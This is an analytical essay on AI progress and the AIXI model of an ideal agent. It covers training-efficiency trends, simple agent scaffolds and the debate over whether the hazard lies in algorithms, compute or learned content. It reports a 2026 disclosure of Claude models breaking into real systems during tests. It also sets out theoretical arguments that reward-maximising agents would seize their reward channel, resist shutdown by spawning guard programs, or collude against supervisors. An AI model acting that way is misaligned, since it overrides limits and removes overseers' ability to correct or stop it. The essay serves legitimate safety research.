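Anthropic's spending fits this explanation. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training and rents for about $2 an hour. At those rates, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Nearly all the money must have gone to other things,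 such as experiments, unreleased models and serving customers.

### Gains in the recipe, not in the equation

Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit, but this does not support worries about the publication of AIXI, because the algorithms in question are parts of the training recipe. They include network design, the balance between network size and data, data selection, and reinforcement learning methods. AIXI's equation has no term for any of these. It has also stayed the same since 2000, so it cannot explain why training became thousands of times more efficient after 2012.

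The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer is the closest any single publication comes to the dangerous algorithm that people fear. It is short and public, and engineers can build what it describes. But the design gave only a modest advantage to anyone without a large computer. It became powerful as companies increased their compute, so it is hard to say whether the idea or the compute was responsible.

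*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some gains depend on private data or secret methods, and that others work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and scaffolding. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic co-founder McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, a developer could not match the best current methods using the published literature alone.

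The measurements are strong evidence that methods matter considerably. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the model will take about 5 × 10²³. At either rate, a fixed legal threshold on training compute would cover fewer and fewer of the models that matter. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold drop, a billion-dollar job would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This calculation assumes that the trends continue and applies only to what today's models can do. An attacker with a cheap old model may also face a defender with an expensive new one.

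### Several explanations for one acceleration

Pretraining loss, a model's average log loss before any further training, is another measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large body of data. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the article published the company's own measurements for the first time.

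*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain, of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A falling loss shows that the predictor has improved, but larger networks, more data and better methods all lower it, so the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause.

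Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their overall capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models such as o3 improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, although these models need more compute for each answer.

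METR has also concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI systems that help with AI research.

The blogger nostalgebraist disputes this explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models had already accelerated by about the same amount in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and coding agents were still too weak to help much. Each company therefore sped up once, by about two times, and Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. The same curve fits both the explanation that AI research is beginning to accelerate itself and the explanation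 that a new training method spread from one company to another.

Even detecting an acceleration is difficult. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which progress was steady, and it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Observers also have only one history to study, in which a handful of companies changed their hardware, data and methods at the same time.

Companies could produce much better evidence by testing combinations of methods and compute that are missing from the historical record. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods seem to be about 3.3 times as efficient. But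 part of this advantage may exist only at the larger scale. To find out, the company trains a model with the new methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale.

Davidson expects the difference to be small when a company measures its progress every few months, because compute grows little in that time. On that view, the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found over a decade would do little to slow a company whose compute had stopped growing. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures needed to test this.

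### The same loop with better models

A trained model on its own only produces text. It needs a scaffold, the software around it, to act. Comparing scaffolds is a way to find out whether an agent's ability comes from the trained model or from the scaffold.

One of the simplest scaffolds is mini-SWE-agent, from the team that made the SWE-bench tests of software repair. Its core is about 100 lines of code. The program sends the model a task description and the history so far, and the model returns a command. The program runs the command, adds the output to the history and sends the model the updated history, repeating this until the model signals that it has finished. AIXI has the same cycle of actions and observations, but this loop contains no planner or world model, so the trained model alone determines each action.

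The SWE-bench team uses this loop to compare models on 500 repair tasks that people have checked:

| Model | Released | Tasks solved with mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | about 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 74% |

The success rate more than tripled in a year with essentially the same 100 lines of code. Forecasters had expected simple agents to do much worse. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that at the start of 2026 basic agents would solve 54% of the tasks and agents with carefully optimised scaffolds, tools and prompts would solve 87%, a gap of 33 points. Opus 4.5 solved about 74% in the minimal loop and about 81% in Anthropic's own tests, a gap of 7 points.

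METR made a similar comparison on longer tasks, running models in its own standard scaffolds and in Claude Code and Codex, the more elaborate agent programs that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It found no significant advantage for the commercial programs.

Scaffolds can still make a large difference. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, more than doubled its score on SWE-bench by rewriting only its scaffold. But it started from a crude scaffold and an older model. Developers have since trained models to use tools, check their work and recover from errors, so newer models need less help from a scaffold to do so.

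That training also confounds the comparison between models. The newer models differ from GPT-4o in compute, data and methods, and some were trained in loops very similar to this one. The repair tasks come from public software projects, so the training data may have included some of the solutions. These problems make it unclear how much of the improvement reflects general ability and which part of training produced it. They do not change the conclusion that the improvement is in the trained model, since the loop hardly changed.

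The results also do not show that planning is unimportant. A reasoning model can write out several approaches, compare them and discard the bad ones before it issues a command. This planning is learned behaviour rather than part of the handwritten software, so an experiment that changes only the scaffold cannot isolate it. Chess and Go systems, by contrast, have separate search programs that experiments can isolate.

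Keeping scaffolds secret would do very little to reduce the danger, because a competent programmer can write a loop like mini-SWE-agent in an afternoon. The loop does almost nothing with a weak model, but with a strong one it is a capable agent.

The harmful conduct that laboratories disclosed in 2026 came from trained models running as agents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

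## What analysis of the ideal agent shows about harmful behaviour

A trained model's aim is hard to infer from its behaviour, whereas AIXI's is known because the equation that defines it includes the quantity it maximises. Although nobody can run AIXI, researchers can work out from this equation what it would do.

### The delusion box

In AIXI's equation, the reward is a number that arrives with each observation. In a real machine, that number has to travel through sensors, wires and memory, and a capable agent may find a way to alter it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) represents this possibility with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which stands between the agent and the world. In each cycle the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's response and passes the result to the agent.

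If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that maximises reward will program the box to replace every reward with 1. It does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *P*r̄ + (1 − *P*), even if every world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

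$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

The agent needs to be two-thirds sure if ordinary work yields a reward of 0.5 and 91% sure if it yields 0.9, so a higher reward for ordinary work only delays the problem.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in what they maximise:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the rewards it receives | sets every reward to 1 |
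| Goal-seeking | the chance of soon making the observations that define its goal | produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | the weight of the hypotheses it rules out | avoids constant use of it |

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but they show only that it would not deceive itself. An agent that values only information would also have a reason to run informative experiments that harm people.

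A reward-seeking agent that gives itself full reward forever may still be dangerous, because it falsifies only the reward and still sees everything else. Ring and Orseau therefore consider a world that can also overwrite the agent's code. Once the box supplies a constant reward of 1, only a change to that code can lower it, so the agent behaves as if its sole purpose were to survive. They argue this for a simplified case, in which the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the reward to 0, and they call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. They also note that a Gödel machine would be no protection, because its proofs would concern the reward it receives, which the box does increase.

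Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, as LessWrong's *Delusion box* notes.

### How an agent would discover its reward channel

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to believe that the box exists. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain how an agent could form that belief from the rewards it receives.

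Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which accurately measures how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, and software passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience what the reward depends on. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen distinguishes two hypotheses about this, a distal model in which the reward equals the number on the box and a proximal model in which it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward perfectly.

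The agent can tell the distal and proximal models apart by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The designers had the distal model in mind, but no observation can refute the proximal one, because the reward comes through the camera.

An agent that has learned this gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees for as long as possible. Cohen says that changing a number in its own memory would not be enough, because somebody could switch the agent off the next day. More resources always help, because they might raise the chance of keeping the reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, for example by protecting the camera from a comet. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy that leaves people with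 none for growing food.

The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

| Assumption | Step it supports | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It thinks of the proximal model | A narrow agent that never has to work out what its reward depends on |
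| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It sees the value of testing the two models | An agent designed to be pessimistic, or to stay close to human behaviour |
| 3. It has no large bias against the proximal model | The model remains plausible enough to test | An agent that has only ever seen chess positions |
| 4. A test is possible and cheap | It runs the test and adopts the proximal model | An agent with a very short horizon, or one that no longer sees its rewards |
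| 5. What no theoretical argument can rule out is probably possible for an agent with enough available actions | Some plan would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | The plan succeeds against human resistance | An agent that is not advanced enough |

Under AIXI's weighting, the assumptions about bias and about the reward lost by testing interact. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.7 per cycle, control of the camera would earn 1, and a test forfeits one cycle's reward. If the proximal model takes 20 bits more to describe than the distal one, it starts with about a millionth of the distal model's weight. The test is then worthwhile if the horizon is longer than about 2.4 million cycles, which is four weeks at one cycle per second. Each further bit doubles the required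 horizon. A chess agent would need a great many extra bits to describe a planet with a computer on it, so no realistic horizon would justify the test.

Some of the exceptions are also proposals for safer designs. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) starts from the same incentive to gain power. Its agent shares a sealed room with a human operator and values only the rewards it receives before the room opens, so power over the outside world would come too late to increase those rewards. An agent that stops seeing rewards cannot test the two models. Cohen expects it to act on both, by guarding a sheet of paper in front of the camera while improving the world.

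### Whether trained agents pursue reward

In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". In his essay, Cohen estimates at least a 39% chance of such a catastrophe if people build human-level AI by 2070. He bases this figure on deliberately optimistic estimates of how likely laws, intervention or a failed assumption are to prevent it. These estimates are personal judgements, and changing a few of them would produce a very different total.

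The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope dispute the assumption that an agent trained with reward will be motivated to seek reward. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and the trained agent may end up pursuing something else that coincided with reward. Most people, for example, do not try to maximise the activity of their brain's reward system, and many refuse a drug because they know it would change what they care about.

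Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to learn in the first few attempts what brings reward in each game, and then pursue it. An agent that earns reward in every kind of setting must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately. Cohen considers people a poor counterexample because many of their drives are innate rather than learned from reward.

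The reply shows that an agent has this ability, but not that the agent would use it on its own training signal. Cohen thinks the agent would discover that this works too. The objection does not apply to AIXI, because its equation adds up only rewards. The conclusion is therefore much firmer for AIXI than for a trained network, whose goals depend on details of training that the equation leaves out.

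Milder versions of the behaviour have already occurred in trained systems. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites agents that exploited simulator errors to earn rewards that would be worth little in the real world, and systems that selected links to maximise clicks and changed the people who clicked. Neither case required the agent to understand its reward channel.

### The anvil

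An agent that guards its reward also has to guard the computer it runs on, but AIXI does not model itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside and cannot die in it. AIXI formalizes an agent like Alexei, a character in Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) who plays such a game, rather than one like Emmy, who is made of the same material as the world around her.

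The blind spot arises because AIXI is incomputable, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI. AIXI can predict an action's consequences, but it cannot treat the action as the output of a machine that obeys the same laws as everything else.

Yudkowsky's standard illustration is a robot with AIXI in its head that considers dropping an anvil on that head. An onlooker can see that the robot would never choose another action, but AIXI can only predict which observations and rewards will come next, and in its experience some always have. If dropping the anvil promises a small reward, AIXI may well do it. Switching the robot off at night would not teach it caution, because it records no cycles while it is off. Its history jumps from evening to morning, which suggests that losing power is harmless.

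Researchers had mostly assumed such failures without proving them. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most obvious fix, an agent called joint AIXI, which uses the universal prior to predict its own actions as well as the environment's responses. They test it in almost the simplest possible environment, where each response copies the action just taken. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. But for at least one sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on the rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct responses falls towards zero.

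The failure depends on how the prior treats programs that stop producing output, which make the predicted probabilities add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment. Whether this also works for random environments is an open problem. The damaging sequence of actions is incomputable and was constructed to defeat the predictor, so joint AIXI might never choose it. Nobody knows how the agent would behave in practice, and these theorems do not address the anvil problem.

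A reflective oracle, described earlier, removes the mismatch because an agent that uses one can include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach underrated. Its main weakness is that the agent still has unlimited computation, so the theory does not yet explain how the agent would reason about making itself faster or smarter.

### Blindness is not restraint

AIXI could resist being switched off even though it cannot represent itself. To protect a machine, it needs only a hypothesis in which rewards stop when that machine breaks. Such a hypothesis can be a short program, and evidence for it is easy to find. A robot controlled by AIXI could watch other robots break, or lose one of its cameras and with it half its view. It would then keep anvils away from its head without knowing that its computation happens there.

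Cohen makes a similar point about off-switches. Designers could build an agent whose predictions all assume that nobody will press its off-switch. The agent would not resist the switch, but it could still foresee that somebody might unplug or bomb it. It would therefore prefer plans that could continue without the agent, such as starting other programs to guard its reward. Once those programs were running, the off-switch would be useless.

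AIXI has a rough substitute for death. A hypothesis may stop producing output, and the recursive definition of value counts everything after that point as zero reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 per cycle. The risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If the first reward is weighted by 1/2 and each later reward by half the previous weight, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3.

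Subtracting 3 from both rewards would not change the behaviour of an agent that could not die. This agent can die, so the safe policy becomes worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, and the agent chooses to risk death. Earlier work by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter identified the same suicidal behaviour in agents that receive only negative rewards. Whether AIXI protects its machine or destroys it can therefore depend on where the designers set zero on the reward scale.

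The blind spot makes AIXI reckless and, given its great abilities, unsafe. In the security tests of 2026, Claude models were also more dangerous because they were wrong about their own situation. However, trained models do not share AIXI's particular blind spot, because they were trained on much text about computers, power supplies and language models.

### An agent that predicts itself

The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses one model for itself and its environment, and each of its hypotheses is a whole universe. With a reflective oracle, these hypotheses can include the true universe, in which case the agent's predictions converge to the truth.

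An embedded agent decides differently from AIXI because it treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. AIXI treats the other player as part of a separate environment, so defecting gets it 2 more points if that player cooperates and 1 more if that player defects. An embedded agent expects its copy to reason as it does. If it thinks the two choices will match with probability *q*, its expected score is 3*q* for cooperating and 5 − 4*q* for defecting, so it cooperates when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

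The universal prior encourages this kind of reasoning. It gives more weight to a universe with two similar agents than to one with two unrelated agents, because similar agents can share code and so make the universe's description shorter. The paper proves that an agent with such a prior always expects some similarity between itself and its surroundings.

The model described earlier prescribed a drug and then took its own prescription as evidence of disease. The embedded agent also learns from its own actions, and it avoids this mistake only to the extent that its beliefs about how those actions are connected to its environment are correct. The paper recommends embedded agents as a theoretical model of today's AI agents, whose underlying networks predict both actions and observations.

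The paper presents cooperation between similar agents as an advantage, and it would be one in negotiations or shared projects. A model of the self makes an agent better at cooperating, but it doesn't determine which agents it cooperates with. Copies of one model could use the same reasoning to act together against the people who supervise them, without communicating.

### Goals other than reward

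If the trouble comes from maximising a signal, one remedy is to have the agent maximise something else. In their paper on value, Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to nearly any utility function, which assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations. They cite Cohen and colleagues' argument as one reason for this extension, because it would let a designer specify the agent's final goal directly.

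The extension requires the designer to decide how to treat hypotheses that stop producing output. Suppose a hypothesis assigns a probability of 60% to a good future (utility 1) and 10% to a bad one (utility 0.2), leaving 30% unassigned. If the missing 30% is interpreted as a chance of death, the designer has to choose a utility for the history ending there, and a choice of 0 gives an expected utility of 0.62. If it is interpreted as ignorance, a cautious agent would assume the worse of the two futures, which gives 0.68. Wyeth and Hutter see no strong reason to interpret the gap as death. They prove that optimal policies exist and that the cautious calculation is somewhat easier to approximate, and they recover AIXI's usual recursive value as a special case.

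A utility function on histories improves safety only to a limited extent, because it still depends on what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had such a function and still used the delusion box. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes an agent that would infer the state of the world from its observations and apply its utility function to that state. Falsifying its inputs would then gain it nothing, because the world would be no better according to its own model.

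Hibbard concedes that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model has a simpler problem, like that of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. It is harder to say which features of a learned model correspond to what people value. Even an agent with a perfectly specified goal could have reasons to gather resources and avoid interruption, since both help with almost any goal.

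### Simulated agents inside the prior

Even with a harmless goal, AIXI might act on predictions that someone else had manipulated. A short program can simulate an entire universe if that universe follows simple laws and the program runs for long enough. In the 2016 essay *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings would evolve in some of these universes. They could work out that the universal prior gives weight to their universe's output, and use that output to influence anyone who relies on the prior. They would predict AIXI's observations correctly for years to keep their weight, then mislead it when it faced an important decision.

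The argument depends on program lengths. An honest program has to specify our universe and the place in it where the agent's data arise. The other program has to specify the beings' universe and the place where they write their output, and the beings work out which data are worth imitating. Suppose specifying either universe takes 500 bits, locating the agent's camera takes another 300, and locating the beings' output takes 50. Suppose also that the beings spread their efforts over 2¹⁰⁰ possible targets, which reduces their program's weight as much as 100 extra bits would. Its effective length is then 650 bits, compared with 800 for the honest program, so it has 2¹⁵⁰ times the weight. With 2⁴⁰⁰ targets, the honest program would have 2¹⁵⁰ times the weight of the other. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to calculate the real ones.

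One reply is that the hypothesis containing the beings loses weight each time they deceive the agent. The bound on Solomonoff's total prediction error still holds, so they cannot do so often. This is less reassuring for an agent than for a forecaster, because an agent can do irreparable damage with one decision. As with the dogmatic prior, the agent cannot use the data to tell the hypotheses apart until it is too late. Critics also doubt that the beings would have a motive, since they would be using their resources to change events in another universe.

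For practical systems, the best reply is that they do not consider such hypotheses. The suffix trees in MC-AIXI-CTW cannot represent a civilisation, and no trained network has the compute to simulate one. *Embedded Agency* describes a related risk that remains, which is that an optimiser may create other optimisers as subroutines, intentionally or not, and these can cause trouble if they become powerful and have different goals. In a trained network, training would produce such a subroutine, so researchers would have to look for it in the network rather than in the universal prior.

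### A motive without a measure of ability

Researchers can use the AIXI specification to work out what kind of harm a capable maximiser might do, such as seizing its reward channel, but not how capable an agent a given computer can support. Ring and Orseau's threshold depends on a belief and an average reward and has no term for compute. The last of Cohen's assumptions applies to a "sufficiently advanced" agent, and Cohen does not expect merely human-level AI to be an existential danger, except by helping to build something more advanced.

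MC-AIXI-CTW maximises reward, so it has the same reason as AIXI to use a delusion box. But the Pacman version's short memory and horizon meant that it could exploit a box only if it was within a few moves, and it had no means of defending one against its programmers. A larger computer would leave its goal unchanged and might make that goal matter in practice, but only experiments can show how much. Genewein and colleagues call the question of how compute translates into capabilities "hard to answer". They look for a partial answer in scaling laws and benchmark scores rather than in the definition of AIXI.

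## Arguments over whether the hazard is an idea, a resource or learned content

AIXI's equation does not determine how large a computer a dangerous planner would need. Some researchers think a gaming PC would be enough, and others expect it to take the largest data centres. The answer matters for policy because chip controls would do little to stop a method that runs on a gaming PC, and keeping the method secret would not help much if anyone with enough chips could rediscover it.

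This disagreement predates today's language models. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a scenario known as "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Yudkowsky thought a small team with a few deep insights might build such a machine. Hanson expected gradual change through many inventions that each made others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway (*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*).

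### A compact algorithm that nobody has found yet

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, defends a position close to Yudkowsky's. He argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random settings and consists of one small unit repeated about 100 million times. People with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot with a few hours of practice, without needing a new kind of brain, and Byrnes expects a machine with the right algorithm to do the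 same.

He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train such a machine from scratch, using about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the compute that GPT-4 needed. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of work and about two years of calendar time. Tens of thousands of people and groups could then train one. On this view the algorithm is the hazard, and the researchers to worry about are those who publish small experiments with new kinds of learning.

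Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could have gone undiscovered despite its value, because some simple ideas take a long time to find. When he wrote, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. His prediction that language models would remain research aids comparable to code libraries and search engines now looks doubtful. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has constructed a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. If a compact algorithm exists, language models may help people find it.

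The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the essay, expects inefficient versions of any new method to come first and to run on large clusters. He thinks someone would have used a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Greenblatt also points out that a method with a short description can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop.

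Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about how quickly a system would pass through the human range. Byrnes compares the future system he describes to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled Go player to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much compute. An increase of that size would barely delay someone who started with one graphics card and could rent hundreds, but it could take years for a company that was already using all of the largest data centre.

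Byrnes returned to the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). One of his examples is nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests the following breakdown of this 600-fold saving:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8× |
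| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5× |

Byrnes concludes that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. A new type of AI would then mature quickly, because little would remain to improve once it worked. But the breakdown of progress in language models is a rough guess, and its largest factor is better data. Byrnes expects his future machine not to depend on training data in this way, so the history of language models is weak evidence about it, as he partly concedes.

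One objection to Byrnes's position is that general intelligence is too complicated to define briefly. AIXI answers that objection, but it does not show that a brief method can also be fast. AIXItl is short and general but too slow to use. A trained language model is fast and fairly general, but its weights take up many gigabytes. The program that trains it is much shorter but may need 10²⁶ operations. The worst-case bounds do not rule out a program that is short, fast and general enough for the real world, but the brain is the only known candidate.

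### Testing the genome argument

Supporters of the compact algorithm often point out that the instructions for a brain have to fit in the human genome. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections. Even at one bit per connection, a full list would need about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes therefore cannot specify the connections one by one, and most of the detail has to come from learning or general rules of growth.

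Growth rules can still produce a lot of inborn structure. A foal stands up within hours of birth, and a spider builds a web without being taught. A small genome therefore does not show that the cortex starts out blank.

The genome's 775 megabytes would make a large program, about 19 million lines of code at 40 bytes a line. If only 1% of the genome mattered for learning, that would still be 62 million bits, and a blind search would face 2 to the power of 62 million possibilities. Evolution searched far more efficiently, but it had hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals. As Hutter feared, the resulting genome may contain information that nobody can derive from a definition of intelligence.

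The comparison with chimpanzees seems more favourable to Byrnes. The two genomes differ in about 35 million single letters, and listing these differences would take roughly 40 megabytes. About half of them arose in the human lineage, and most probably have no effect. However, these changes modified a brain that already worked. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the human brain as largely a scaled-up primate brain. If that is right, part of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from brain size, which is closer to compute than to a new algorithm.

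The length of a program also does not determine how long it has to run. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Over twenty years, 10¹⁵ per second adds up to about 6 × 10²³ operations, 30 times Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²². Byrnes's figure works out to about 3 × 10¹³ per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

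The brain is good evidence that one general learner can master many fields on about 20 watts. It is weaker evidence that researchers could write such a learner as a short program, or that the program would need little compute on ordinary chips.

### Ability as accumulated content

Hanson treats intelligence as a name for average ability across many mental tasks, with ability at each task improving through its own tools and knowledge. On this view, no single discovery matters much, and powerful AI will come from an industry whose members build up and trade a large stock of useful content. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler similarly expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each developed for a bounded task. Together, these services could do almost any job without a single agent that pursues its own goals.

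Human learning offers some support for the learned-content view. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the appearance of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders, keys and monsters. The rules stayed the same, but the time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Much of their apparent talent for learning new games came from knowledge they already had.

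Language models provide even better support for the view that the hazard lies in learned content. Byrnes himself attributes their power almost entirely to imitation of human text. Without the books, code and conversations that people wrote, the same architecture and compute would produce a far less useful model.

However, people do not have to supply content piece by piece. In 2008 Hanson spoke well of Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his staff had been entering common-sense facts by hand since 1984. Systems that learn from data have since overtaken it in almost every use. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and produced its own knowledge of the game. Yudkowsky cited this in 2017 as evidence for his side. Byrnes gives the human example of deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language and created a new one among themselves.

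Events also count against the expectation that AI would consist of many separate systems. One language model can now write code, translate and prove theorems, and companies usually adapt a general model to a new task instead of building a specialised one. Hanson was closer to right about how AI would be developed, since thousands of people contributed to these models over many years and no small team with a secret pulled far ahead.

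A competent agent needs a great deal of knowledge, but its designer does not have to supply it, because an agent like AIXI can learn it from observation. If Hanson is right about what makes an agent capable, the hazard lies in trained weights, data and working tools.

### General methods with a great deal of compute

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject, and by a large margin. In his account, built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a simpler method wins because computing has become much cheaper in the meantime.

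Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, a program using massive search defeated Kasparov after years of work on programs that imitated human understanding. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, when researchers combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced handwritten detectors for edges and simple shapes. He concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

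Sutton also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants designers to build in only the methods that can discover such contents. He therefore agrees with Hanson about what a capable mind contains, and with Yudkowsky that designers do not have to write it all down.

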